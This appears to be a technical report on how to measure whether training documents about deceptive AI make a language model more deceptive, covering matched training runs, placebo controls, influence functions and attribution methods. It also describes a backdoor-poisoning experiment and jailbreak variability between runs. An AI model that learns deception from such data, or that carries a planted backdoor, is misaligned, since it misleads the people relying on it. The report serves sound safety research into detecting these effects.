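The weights of the injected models moved far from those of their twins. For the invented account, the distance grew from 1.4 at fifty steps after the insertion to 237 at the end. Two twins with different seeds ended up 533 apart, so changing one row moved the weights about 44% as far as changing the seed. Inserting random characters moved the weights as far as inserting prose.

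This large movement made little difference to how well the models predicted text. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how much worse the mixtures predicted held-out text than the originals did. Mixing an injected model with its twin raised the loss by at most 0.15 nats, about 3% of the 4.9-nat increase from mixing two twins with different seeds. But this is a general measure of prediction, so it could miss a change in one kind of behavior.

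The runs diverge because the new row changes one update, so every later update starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up. This can happen whatever the content of the new text. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed as little as a single weight early in training and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. The two copies still became measurably different networks. Changes made later in training had much less effect.

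A comparison between a test run and its twin therefore contains three things:

test run − twin = c + a + u

Here c is the effect of the content under test, a is the average effect of replacing text with any documents of this kind, and u is the random effect of divergence in that pair. A placebo run with the same seed gives

placebo run − twin = a + v

where v is its own random divergence. Subtracting the second comparison from the first leaves

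test run − placebo run = c + (u − v)

The placebo removes a, and averaging over several seeds shrinks the last term. A single twin run does neither.

In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the models in one injected condition ended training 0.052 nats away from their twins on a passage they had never trained on, and the difference was in the same direction at all eight seeds. Random divergence would rarely produce such agreement. The cause may be the text around the passage, which was the same in all the injected rows, but the experiment can't confirm this. A researcher who compared injected models only with their twins could easily have mistaken this shared drift for an effect of one passage.

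Random variation between training runs can change a model's behavior substantially even when the seeds match. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated a one-billion-parameter pretraining run from its original seed. They found that after the same safety training, the models' refusals matched barely more closely than those of models with different seeds.

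### Thousands of documents in one run

Another way to deal with noise is to insert many documents and compare them with similar ones left out. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated its official 50-billion-token midtraining with their own documents inserted. The institute had already released a run with the same seed, which served as the matched run, so the researchers had to midtrain only one model.

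The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The two documents in each pair were similar in source, length and how well the model predicted them before the insertion. A coin flip determined which one went into the training text. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens.

For each document, the researchers calculated a gain: its average log-probability per token under the treated model minus the same average under the twin. They then subtracted the gain of the left-out document from the gain of its inserted partner. The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once and was new to the model. Across these pairs, the difference averaged 0.022 nats per token, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of them.

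Even so, the researchers could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the left-out documents, they identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The differences between partners had a standard deviation of 0.031 nats, larger than the average effect. But this variation averages out over pairs, and 13 pairs were enough for 80% power in a one-sided test.

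A lasting effect of 0.022 nats doesn't contradict Speck and Shepard's null results, because it is below both of their minimum detectable effects. The timing of the insertions also differed. Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 points during midtraining and found that the effect of documents inserted early peaked at 0.084 nats and kept about a fifth of that, while the effect of documents inserted late peaked at 0.022 nats and kept about four-fifths. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run, which reduced the effect of late documents but also left less training to overwrite them. By the end, early and late documents had nearly the same effect, so testing only the finished model would not have revealed any forgetting.

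The researchers then put both models through the full official post-training, with the same data and seeds, and 89% of the average effect remained. That effect is on how well the model predicts the inserted text. The planted product preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment, which are closer to behavior than text prediction is, mostly faded.

The institute had trained the released run on 256 processors, whereas Banaei and colleagues trained theirs on 16 with somewhat different software, so the two runs could have begun to diverge before the first insertion. This mattered little for the comparison between partners. When the researchers replaced this released run with another that had a different seed, they needed 14 pairs instead of 13.

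### Why this power does not carry over to dispositions

A developer could use this method on the 300 articles and their placebos. With a suitable reference model, 300 pairs would be far more than enough to show that a model had trained on the articles, but the developer would still not know whether the articles had made the model more deceptive.

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers into the training data once and left out matched papers. The inserted papers gained about 0.065 nats per token relative to the twin, and the left-out papers gained 0.042 nats even though neither model had trained on them. The test subtracts the 0.042 nats that both groups gained and uses only the remaining 0.023 nats.

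That is the right thing to do when testing whether a model trained on a document. The gain shared by both groups probably comes from training on many other arXiv papers, and it can be badly misleading. When the researchers compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers.

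For a disposition, the developer wants to measure the shared gain. A deception test consists of situations that were not in the inserted articles, so any shift in its score must come from an effect that spreads beyond them. The articles could have changed the model's response to any ordinary prompt, so no group of prompts within the run can serve as a baseline to subtract, and the developer has to compare the whole model with another model.

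This changes the unit of replication, which for a disposition shift is the training run. Each of Banaei and colleagues' pairs gave a separate estimate of the effect of inserting a document, because a separate coin flip decided each one. The gain of 0.042 nats, by contrast, comes from one treated run and one twin. Scoring more arXiv papers, like adding test questions, would not show how much of that gain would recur in a second pair of runs.

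Other evidence suggests that the shared gain was mostly real. Two of the institute's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats on average on text the researchers never inserted, and the gain was largest for arXiv, which made up 90% of the inserted tokens. Banaei and colleagues still can't rule out that the differences in hardware and software contributed to the gain. A few hundred documents wouldn't necessarily have such an effect, because the inserted arXiv text came to about 61 million tokens, some 135 times as much as the three hundred articles would contain.

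Learning the inserted text also doesn't guarantee a wider effect on the model. Wei and colleagues inserted questions and answers from standard tests into pretraining, and on several tests a single copy improved the model's accuracy on those questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly stayed the same, and on one test it fell. A model could likewise become familiar with the three hundred articles without behaving differently.

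### Making repeated runs cheaper

If every observation takes a training run, shorter runs would reduce the cost of each observation. OLMo 2 1B's midtraining uses one-eightieth as many tokens as its pretraining. By the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one midtraining run would take an H100 processor about 310 hours at 40% of its peak speed, and would cost about $620 at the hourly rate used for the earlier estimates.

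Branching from a late checkpoint may also make the runs in a pair more alike, since Kwok and colleagues found that late disturbances cause less divergence. But in some of their fine-tuning tests, language models with more pretraining were less stable, so the experimenter still has to measure how well matched runs agree on the behaviour score.

Results from such branches are narrower in scope because the branches all share one pretraining run, and a model from a different run might respond differently to the articles. The timing of the insertion also matters. Wei and colleagues trained some one-billion-parameter models with the inserted text confined to one quarter of pretraining. The finished models had not memorised text inserted in the first quarter, but they had memorised text inserted in the last quarter more than text spread over the whole run. If dispositions follow the same pattern,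 an experiment on midtraining will overestimate the effect of articles scattered through pretraining.

Training smaller models also reduces the computing power needed. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Across these datasets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of 760-million-parameter models closely, although the small models used 175 times less computing power. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. Their smallest models (40 million parameters) were less reliable on two of the six test sets.

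Those datasets differed as much as Wikipedia differs from a general sample of the web, so their effects are much easier to rank than the effect of replacing three hundred documents. Khaddaj and colleagues also measured prediction loss rather than dispositions. A small model can help a developer choose a test format or find mistakes in the insertion procedure. It is less useful for ruling out an effect, because data that changes a large model may do little to a small one. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted the same material into the training data of models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and its effects generally grew with model size.

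Their main proposal is to run several experiments in the same training run. They carried out ten at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the text. Five of the ten repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings. The model's accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the corresponding model without the experiments.

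The approach requires the experiments to be independent, meaning that each one's distribution of results stays the same whichever others are in the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk check this before full training by briefly training an intermediate checkpoint on text that includes about 1% data from one experiment, then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant interactions among their ten experiments. When they applied the same check to standard benchmarks, training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a related test by 6.2 points. Wei and colleagues ran a similar check, training separate models on their copyright, privacy and test-question insertions. The separate models behaved like the model that had received all three.

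A developer could use this idea to study eight traits at once, with three hundred test documents and three hundred placebos for each trait. For each seed, the developer would randomly choose which traits get test documents and which get placebos in one run, then reverse the assignment in a second run. Every pair of runs would provide a comparison for all eight traits. Studying eight traits would therefore take as many pairs as studying one, and the training compute per trait would fall to about an eighth.

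This design is risky for studying dispositions. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn about combining experiments that target similar behaviours, and articles about deceptive AI might well affect flattery or power-seeking too. Random assignment would stop such interactions from consistently favouring one result, but the interactions would still add noise. A brief preliminary check could also miss an interaction of half a point, as large as the effect the developer is looking for.

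The developer may also want to test how the documents affect the finished assistant without post-training every model. Nutter and colleagues' grafting method does this by adding a base model's weight changes to a finished assistant. In one comparison, a model that was midtrained and then post-trained in the normal order was more similar to a grafted model than to an assistant trained directly on the documents. However, grafting sometimes weakened the intended behaviour. Grafted 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 43 out of 100 for the behaviour, compared with 75 for assistants trained directly on the documents. Grafting could therefore hide a small shift, so it is better for preliminary tests than for the final measurement.

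### A protocol for three hundred documents

A developer could use matched training runs to test whether adding the three hundred articles to OLMo 2 1B's midtraining raises its score on a deception test by at least half a percentage point.

1. Pre-register the deception test, the scoring method, the smallest effect of interest, the rule for setting the number of runs and the planned analysis.
2. Write a placebo version of each article with the deception edited out, keeping the length, format and topic the same. Score both sets with the starting checkpoint to check that they are about equally hard to predict. In one of Banaei and colleagues' comparisons, the inserted papers were in LaTeX and their partners were text extracted from PDFs, and the twin's scores separated the two groups even though it had trained on neither.
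3. Load the last checkpoint before midtraining, along with its optimizer state. For each seed, fix the data order and choose three hundred random positions between documents. Insert the articles there in the test run and the placebos in the placebo run, replacing the same original text in both.
4. Train the two runs on the same hardware and software. Check the order of the data and confirm that every inserted document contributed to training. Banaei and colleagues discovered that a filter for repetitive text had prevented two of their documents from having any effect.
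5. For the first ten seeds, also train a run with no inserted text. Use the differences between these runs and the placebo runs to estimate how much matched runs vary, and set the number of pairs before looking at any deception scores from the test runs.
6. Train five further pairs with 30,000 articles or placebos instead of three hundred. If even this dose doesn't change the score, the test may be insensitive or the model too small, and a null result for three hundred articles would mean little.
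7. Check that the test runs predict the articles better than the placebo runs do, using the passages that differ between the two versions. This is the kind of comparison for which a few dozen documents are enough. It confirms that the model learned from the articles, but not that its disposition changed.
8. Give every base model the deception test. Then put both models in each pair through the same post-training, with the same data and seeds, and test them again.
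9. Reduce each model's answers to one score, subtract the placebo score from the test score for each seed, and analyse those differences. Report the average with its 95% interval, whether or not it is significant.

The developer also has to decide whether to use the same articles in every pair of runs. Repeating one set over many seeds measures the effect of that set. If the claim is about articles of this kind in general, each pair should use a fresh sample from a larger collection. Speck and Shepard had only one true and one invented passage, and they note that no number of seeds could have made up for having so few. Since matching runs by seed had barely reduced the variation in their main measure, in hindsight they would have spent the same budget on more passages.

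The cost depends mainly on how well the pairing works. Twenty-five pairs would be enough under the earlier assumptions of a two-point standard deviation between runs and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs. Adding the ten runs without insertions and the five high-dose pairs brings the total to 70 runs, or about $43,000 before post-training and testing. If pairing doesn't help at all, the total rises to 522 runs and about $320,000. A large developer could afford either, but these figures apply only to articles added during the midtraining of a small model. To scatter the same articles through the model's four trillion tokens of pretraining, the developer would have to repeat pretraining for every run, at roughly $50,000 each.

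## Influence scores and how well they predict retraining

A developer needs dozens of runs to measure the effect of one set of documents, even when the runs are well matched. Influence scores, which estimate a document's effect from gradients, require only one trained model, and a developer could in principle calculate them for the whole corpus.

### From extra emphasis to a score

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the trained model's weights would change if a document were counted slightly more heavily during training, rather than removed.

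Suppose the training text has n documents. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z for a model with weights θ, and the trained weights θ* make the average loss over all n documents as low as possible. Counting z more heavily by a small amount ε means minimising

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Two quantities determine how far the best weights move. The gradient of z, g(z), has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes curvature, or how fast the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. The lower the curvature, the further the weights can move before the model gets clearly worse on other documents.

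At θ*, the gradients of all the documents cancel out. The extra emphasis on z upsets this balance by ε g(z), and the weights shift until the rest of the training text restores it:

H × shift = −ε g(z), so shift = −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. Now let f be the query, such as the model's loss on a deceptive answer, and g(f) its gradient. Multiplying the shift by g(f), entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the change in the query:

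f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) × g(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The influence score is the product g(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). If f is the loss on some text, a positive score means that removing z would make the model worse at predicting that text.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the steps. It trains on 100 examples. For half of them, its prediction is 2a + b and the correct answers average 4. For the other half, its prediction is 2a − b and the correct answers average 2. The loss is half the squared error, so training settles on a = 1.5 and b = 1. The query is a + 3b, which equals 4.5 after training. One example in the first half has a correct answer of 5, and the effect of removing it on the query follows in four steps.

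1. The model predicts 4 for the example, an error of −1. The example's gradient is (−2, −1), so raising a lowers its loss twice as fast as raising b.
2. The curvature is 4 for a and 1 for b, with no interaction between them. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives (−0.5, −1).
3. Removing the example moves the weights by a hundredth of this, or (−0.005, −0.01).
4. The query changes by −0.005 + 3 × (−0.01) = −0.035.

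Retraining on the other 99 examples changes the query by −0.0357, so the estimate is about 2% too small. The Hessian matters even in this small case. Based on the gradient alone, we would expect a to move further than b, but b moves twice as far as a because the loss on the other examples curves less along b.

Koh and Liang found something similar in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a new 7. When they included it, some of those images turned out to be harmful. They also tested the scores on logistic regression (a simple classifier) trained on 55,000 images of all ten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. This was a favourable case, because logistic regression has a single best set of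 weights that training can reach.

### Approximations and what they cost

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 125 million weights it would have about 16 quadrillion entries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to avoid working with the full matrix and described a fourth.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Work beyond one gradient per document |
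|---|---|---|
| GradSim (gradient similarity) | Nothing; it compares the gradients directly | None |
| TrackStar | A matrix of how entries in the compressed gradients vary together | One pass over the gradients |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | One pass over the training text |
| EK-FAC | The same matrices, with corrected curvature values | Two passes over the training text |

K-FAC uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If these vary independently, two small matrices can describe the layer's curvature. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights. Its full block of the Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries, whereas the two small matrices have 10 million in total.

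TrackStar also downweights gradient directions that would otherwise dominate the scores, such as ones that almost every query shares. It takes less compute than K-FAC because it works entirely on compressed gradients, but its matrix is only loosely related to the true Hessian.

Even the cheapest method needs a gradient for every document it scores. Computing one takes about as much arithmetic as training on the document once, so a pass over the whole corpus costs roughly as much as pretraining. For a model like those of Tice and colleagues, a pass would cost about $40,000 with GradSim and three times as much with EK-FAC. A developer can save money by estimating the curvature from a sample of the text. Storing the gradients is also a problem. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. For a model with 200 such matrices and a corpus the size of Olmo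 3's, the compressed gradients would fill about six petabytes at two bytes per number.

Researchers therefore usually score only a sample of the text. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, sampled 5 million sentences. A random sample of 5 million documents from Olmo 3's pretraining text would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the three hundred deception articles. A developer who already suspects the articles can add them to the sample, but then the scores no longer help find them.

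Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length so a few documents with very large gradients wouldn't dominate. The resulting scores can rank documents, but they no longer estimate how much the model would change.

### What the score estimates in a neural network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the difference between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

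Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. For logistic regression both lead to the same weights, but a neural network has many good sets of weights, and retraining can reach a different one. Researchers also add a constant to the Hessian because otherwise they often couldn't invert it. This damping has the same effect as penalising any move away from the trained weights. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the gradients don't fully cancel as the derivation requires. The remaining two sources of error are treating a curved response as a straight line and inverting the Hessian only approximately.

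The researchers measured these parts in models ranging from simple classifiers to a two-layer language model. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap, and unfinished training contributed the most in the language model. Training for large language models also stops well short of a minimum, so the same problem probably affects them.

Bae and colleagues defined a quantity that the scores do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function. To calculate it, they start from the trained model and adjust its weights to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data. The result is a local response, in which this particular model fits one example less well but otherwise stays as close as possible to what it was.

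Influence scores were compared with actual changes in test loss for five neural networks that classified handwritten digits. The scores' correlation with the local response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Their correlation with the effect of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlations were only slightly higher when retraining started from the trained weights, ranging from −0.28 to 0.51.

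Each correlation is based on removing 20 random examples, one at a time. Removing one ordinary image has a tiny effect, and matched runs diverge after any small change, so part of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining may be noise in the retraining. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with single noisy runs. Methods that model this randomness are meant to separate retraining noise from errors in the influence scores.

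Bae and colleagues argue that the local response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for measuring a disposition shift, because Δ(S) is defined as the result of retraining. Articles that a model saw early in training might have changed how it learned from everything afterwards. A small adjustment to the finished weights can't capture that effect, so a low score for the three hundred articles would not rule out a shift.

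### Testing whether the scores recover removed text

Few studies had tested whether high-scoring pretraining documents contain what a model needed to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the full training data and a second on the same data after removing all text with a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, because they could reasonably assume that the removed text had taught the first model those answers. They then checked whether the influence scores ranked that text highly.

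They applied this to four points of English grammar, using GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test question was a pair of sentences, one correct and one not:

- "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself" (reflexives)
- "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore" (words that normally need a negative)
- "There are few cars" against "There are all cars" ("there are" with a quantity)
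- "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?" (question word order)

For each pair, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives results for the largest models. The last three columns show the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed text.

| Grammar point | Accuracy, full → filtered (%) | Questions kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
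|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0 → 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Words needing a negative | 86.0 → 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with a quantity | 98.1 → 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 58.7 → 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its success rate ranged from 30% to 86%. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct, because the filters were imperfect. The filter for question word order missed about 38% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, and any sentence it missed counted as an error when a method ranked it highly.

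The researchers also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was uncommon. For a model trained on a mixed corpus, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts. For one trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind. Both figures are far above chance, since the removed text made up only about 1% of each corpus.

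Keyword search was a strong baseline. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. For reflexives, its top ten sentences always came from the removed text, compared with 30% for K-FAC. BM25 matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the rest. Its poor result on facts was partly due to the test. The correct and incorrect statements differed only in the answer, so subtracting one ranking from the other reduced BM25 to a search for that single word.

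Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one part of the fact. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which looks more like an artefact. The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts.

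Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed and shuffled the data separately for each model, so chance affected which questions they kept. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to other questions. Run-to-run variation could produce the same pattern, in which case many of the 261 facts may not have depended on the removed text.

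### Why a disposition does not fit this test

The design requires that a filter can separate text with the property from text without it, and that specific examples carry the property, so that it does not emerge from interactions among many texts. Sindlinger and colleagues call this an idealisation and chose properties that seemed likely to fit. Even facts fitted poorly, since the filtered Wikipedia model still learned 398 of the 659 supported facts that the full model learned.

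Dispositions probably fit worse on both counts. A word filter can find sentences containing "himself", but it would miss much of the text that bears on deception, such as novels, court reports and advice columns that never use the word "deception". And if a model's readiness to deceive comes from the combined effect of millions of such texts, no small set of examples accounts for it.

A developer who inserts the three hundred articles knows which documents to remove, but confirming that they taught the model anything is much harder. A half-point shift on a test of 4,174 questions amounts to about 21 questions, while two models trained with different seeds could easily answer several hundred differently. The developer has no way to pick out the 21 that depend on the articles. The only way to validate the scores for this case is to measure the shift by retraining many times, which the scores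 were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the grammar results, when K-FAC did recover a reflexive sentence for the largest model, the sentence contained the same reflexive as the query 96% of the time. Articles about deceptive AI might influence a model's answer in a situation that shares almost no words with them, and K-FAC could miss that influence.

### Documents that matter only together

The leave-one-out effects of similar articles can add up to far less than their joint effect. Suppose that m articles raise a deception score by 10m/(m + 5) points, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, much as the product preferences did in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Three hundred articles would raise the score by 9.8 points, but removing one of them would lower it by only 0.0005 points. Even if every influence score matched the leave-one-out effect perfectly, all three hundred would add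 up to 0.16 points, about a sixtieth of the true total. The sum would be correct if the effect were proportional to the number of articles.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, with a backdoor in an image classifier. They poisoned 20 of about 50,000 training photographs so that the model would mislabel any picture containing a certain mark. When they ranked all the photographs by influence score, only 2 of the 20 poisoned ones were in the top 190.

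Better approximations would not have solved this, because many of the poisoned photographs had leave-one-out effects almost as small as those of clean ones. The researchers measured these effects directly, by retraining without individual photographs. In a similar experiment with 50 poisoned photographs, removing up to half the training data at random left the backdoor intact.

They avoided the problem by measuring each photograph's effect in smaller training sets, where the others could not always make up for its absence. For each model, they chose an inclusion rate, such as 20% or 60%, and kept each photograph with that probability. After training many models this way, they fitted a regression that used the list of photographs in each model's training set to predict the strength of its backdoor. A photograph's coefficient estimates how much adding it changes that strength, averaged over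 many possible training sets. If the inclusion rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this average is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member of a team contributes.

With 20 poisoned photographs, 95.3% of those the method selected were really poisoned, and it found 58.8% of the poisoned ones. The number of models it needs is roughly

c × k × log₂ N

where N is the number of training examples, k is the number that matter and c is a constant that the researchers set between 8 and 48. For this experiment, c was 8, which gives about 2,500 models. Each took under two minutes to train, so the whole set took about 75 hours of computing. The researchers also tried a shortcut, which was to fine-tune the finished model on each subset instead of training from scratch. This was about 14 times faster, but with the same number of models the method found only 0.8% of the poisoned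 photographs. It took six times as many to reach 64.8%.

For three hundred articles among Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents, the formula gives about 76,000 models, which would cost $3 billion at $40,000 each. The method also assumes that only a few examples matter, which is reasonable for a backdoor but doubtful for deception.

Grouping the documents reduces the number of models needed. In an experiment with product reviews, Lin and colleagues poisoned the reviews of 15 out of about 307,000 users. They sorted the users into groups of 1,000 by the date of their first review, and included or excluded whole groups before sampling individual users. With about 1,600 models, this method found 60% of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms. Without grouping, the same number of models found none.

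A developer could similarly divide a corpus by website or topic and include each group in a random half of the runs, so that every run provides evidence about every group. Under the earlier assumptions of a two-point standard deviation and a half-point shift, about 500 runs would measure each group's effect as precisely as 500 runs devoted to that group alone, provided that the groups' effects roughly add up and contribute little noise of their own. But each model would train on only half the text, and the method works only if the grouping keeps the three hundred articles together. If they came from three hundred different websites, each group would contain only one of them, and its effect would again be too small to detect.

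### Repetition and shared words

Repeating a fact across documents also makes those documents harder to find by influence score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. Some facts described a made-up function that always returns the same value. The researchers varied the number of differently worded documents per fact and counted how many of those documents each method ranked at the top.

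TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each function had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The low scores may be partly correct, since each of the 50 documents is largely redundant. But a correct leave-one-out estimate doesn't much help someone find where the model learned the fact.

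The researchers then added irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function. TRAK's success rate dropped to almost zero, even with one document per fact, and EK-FAC's also fell. BM25 did well throughout, because every function had a distinctive name that appeared in both the question and the relevant documents. BM25 would probably do worse on the three hundred articles, which don't share a rare word with ordinary prompts.

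Part of the trouble lies in how most methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few may contain the relevant information. The usual training loss makes this worse, because the gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident about it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

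When the model gives the token that states the fact a probability of 0.99, that token contributes only a hundredth of what it would under log-odds. With log-odds and an average over only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one case, switching to log-odds alone moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

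This fix might help less with dispositions. A made-up function has one token that gives the answer, while an article about a deceptive AI system may spread its tone and its picture of how such systems behave across hundreds of tokens, none of which matters much alone.

### How far the methods agree

A developer could have more confidence in attribution methods if different ones identified the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 documents per model. They compared 12 methods from four families, which score documents by gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) or shared words.

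Across models and datasets, methods from different families ranked the documents very differently. Even within the gradient family, rankings with and without a Hessian had almost no correlation on average. But when the researchers fitted a rule for each query, one method's scores could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. The rule had only one adjustable number, whose sign could differ between queries. So the methods probably agree on some queries and nearly reverse each other's order on others, and these cancel out in the average.

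Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the methods to retraining, so their results don't show which one is right, but they do show that the choice of method can determine the answer. If a developer reports that the three hundred articles rank highly for deception, readers should ask whether they also rank highly under a method from another family. Agreement would be weak evidence if both methods were only responding to shared words. When Schoenegger and Roth inspected individual cases, BM25's results often seemed to be driven by repeated phrases in the prompts, while gradient and embedding methods more often grouped documents with a similar structure.

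### Removing the top-ranked documents

A developer can check whether acting on influence scores changes a model, whatever the scores estimate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests this on an existing benchmark of factual questions. The researchers removed the highest-ranked training documents, retrained with eight seeds and measured the drop in accuracy. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK's rankings and by 40% when TRAK used the log-odds gradient. For EK-FAC, using the log-odds gradient and scoring only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

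In concurrent work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues looked for less obvious sources of 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside the sentences that a filter would catch, then removed the most influential of the rest. This lowered grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore identify useful text that a filter misses, which is encouraging for dispositions, where no good filter exists.

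These tests removed documents that the scores had selected from the whole training set, and the effects were large enough to see in a few runs. A developer could test for deception the same way, by removing the few thousand documents with the highest influence scores and, in matched runs, the same number of random documents on similar topics. One difficulty is that the queries would have to capture a general trait instead of a single answer. If the removal lowered the deception score by several points, a few runs per group might be enough to detect the drop. To find out how much of it came from the three hundred articles, the developer would have to remove them separately, which would take about as many runs as an insertion experiment.

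## Attribution methods that allow for randomness in training

Influence scores usually come from one trained model, but a document can rank highly in one training run and look irrelevant in another. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the order of two images of the same digit. One image got a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

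The true effects of training examples also vary between training runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained small image classifiers without each training image in turn, using ten different sets of starting weights. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the effect could be distinguished from noise. The average p-value was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for photographs, so most effects could easily be due to chance. When the starting weights were fixed and only the data order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. But with a larger model, the average for digits rose again, to 0.79.

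A few pairs did show a consistent effect, and the researchers recommend trusting attribution only for those. They also found that a stable score can be misleading, since one gradient method had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while the average for the true effects was 0.33.

### One model or the average model

The effect of the three hundred articles on one model can differ from Δ(S), their average effect over seeds. For example, they might raise deception by 1.5 points under one seed, lower it by 0.9 under another and raise it by 0.9 under a third, an average increase of 0.5 points.

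Someone investigating a released model that deceived a user needs to know how much the articles affected that model, while someone deciding whether to filter such articles out of the next corpus needs their average effect across training runs. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, warns that researchers often confuse the two. It adds that text seen later in training has more influence on a model, so the articles' effect on one model depends partly on where they happened to fall in its training data.

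### Predicting the whole distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to predict how removing documents would change the whole distribution of outcomes across seeds, not only the average. They can summarise that change by the shift in the average, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

The average may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that a few runs produce models that deceive on 60% of questions.

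| | Without the articles | With the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs per 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Deception rate in the other runs | 20% | 19.2% |
| Average over all runs | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Standard deviation | 4 points | 7 points |

The articles barely change the average, but they triple the chance that a single training run produces a badly deceptive model, from 1% to 3%. Small experiments would usually miss this. Ten runs with the articles would include no bad run about 74% of the time, and detecting the increase with 80% power would take roughly 760 runs per group.

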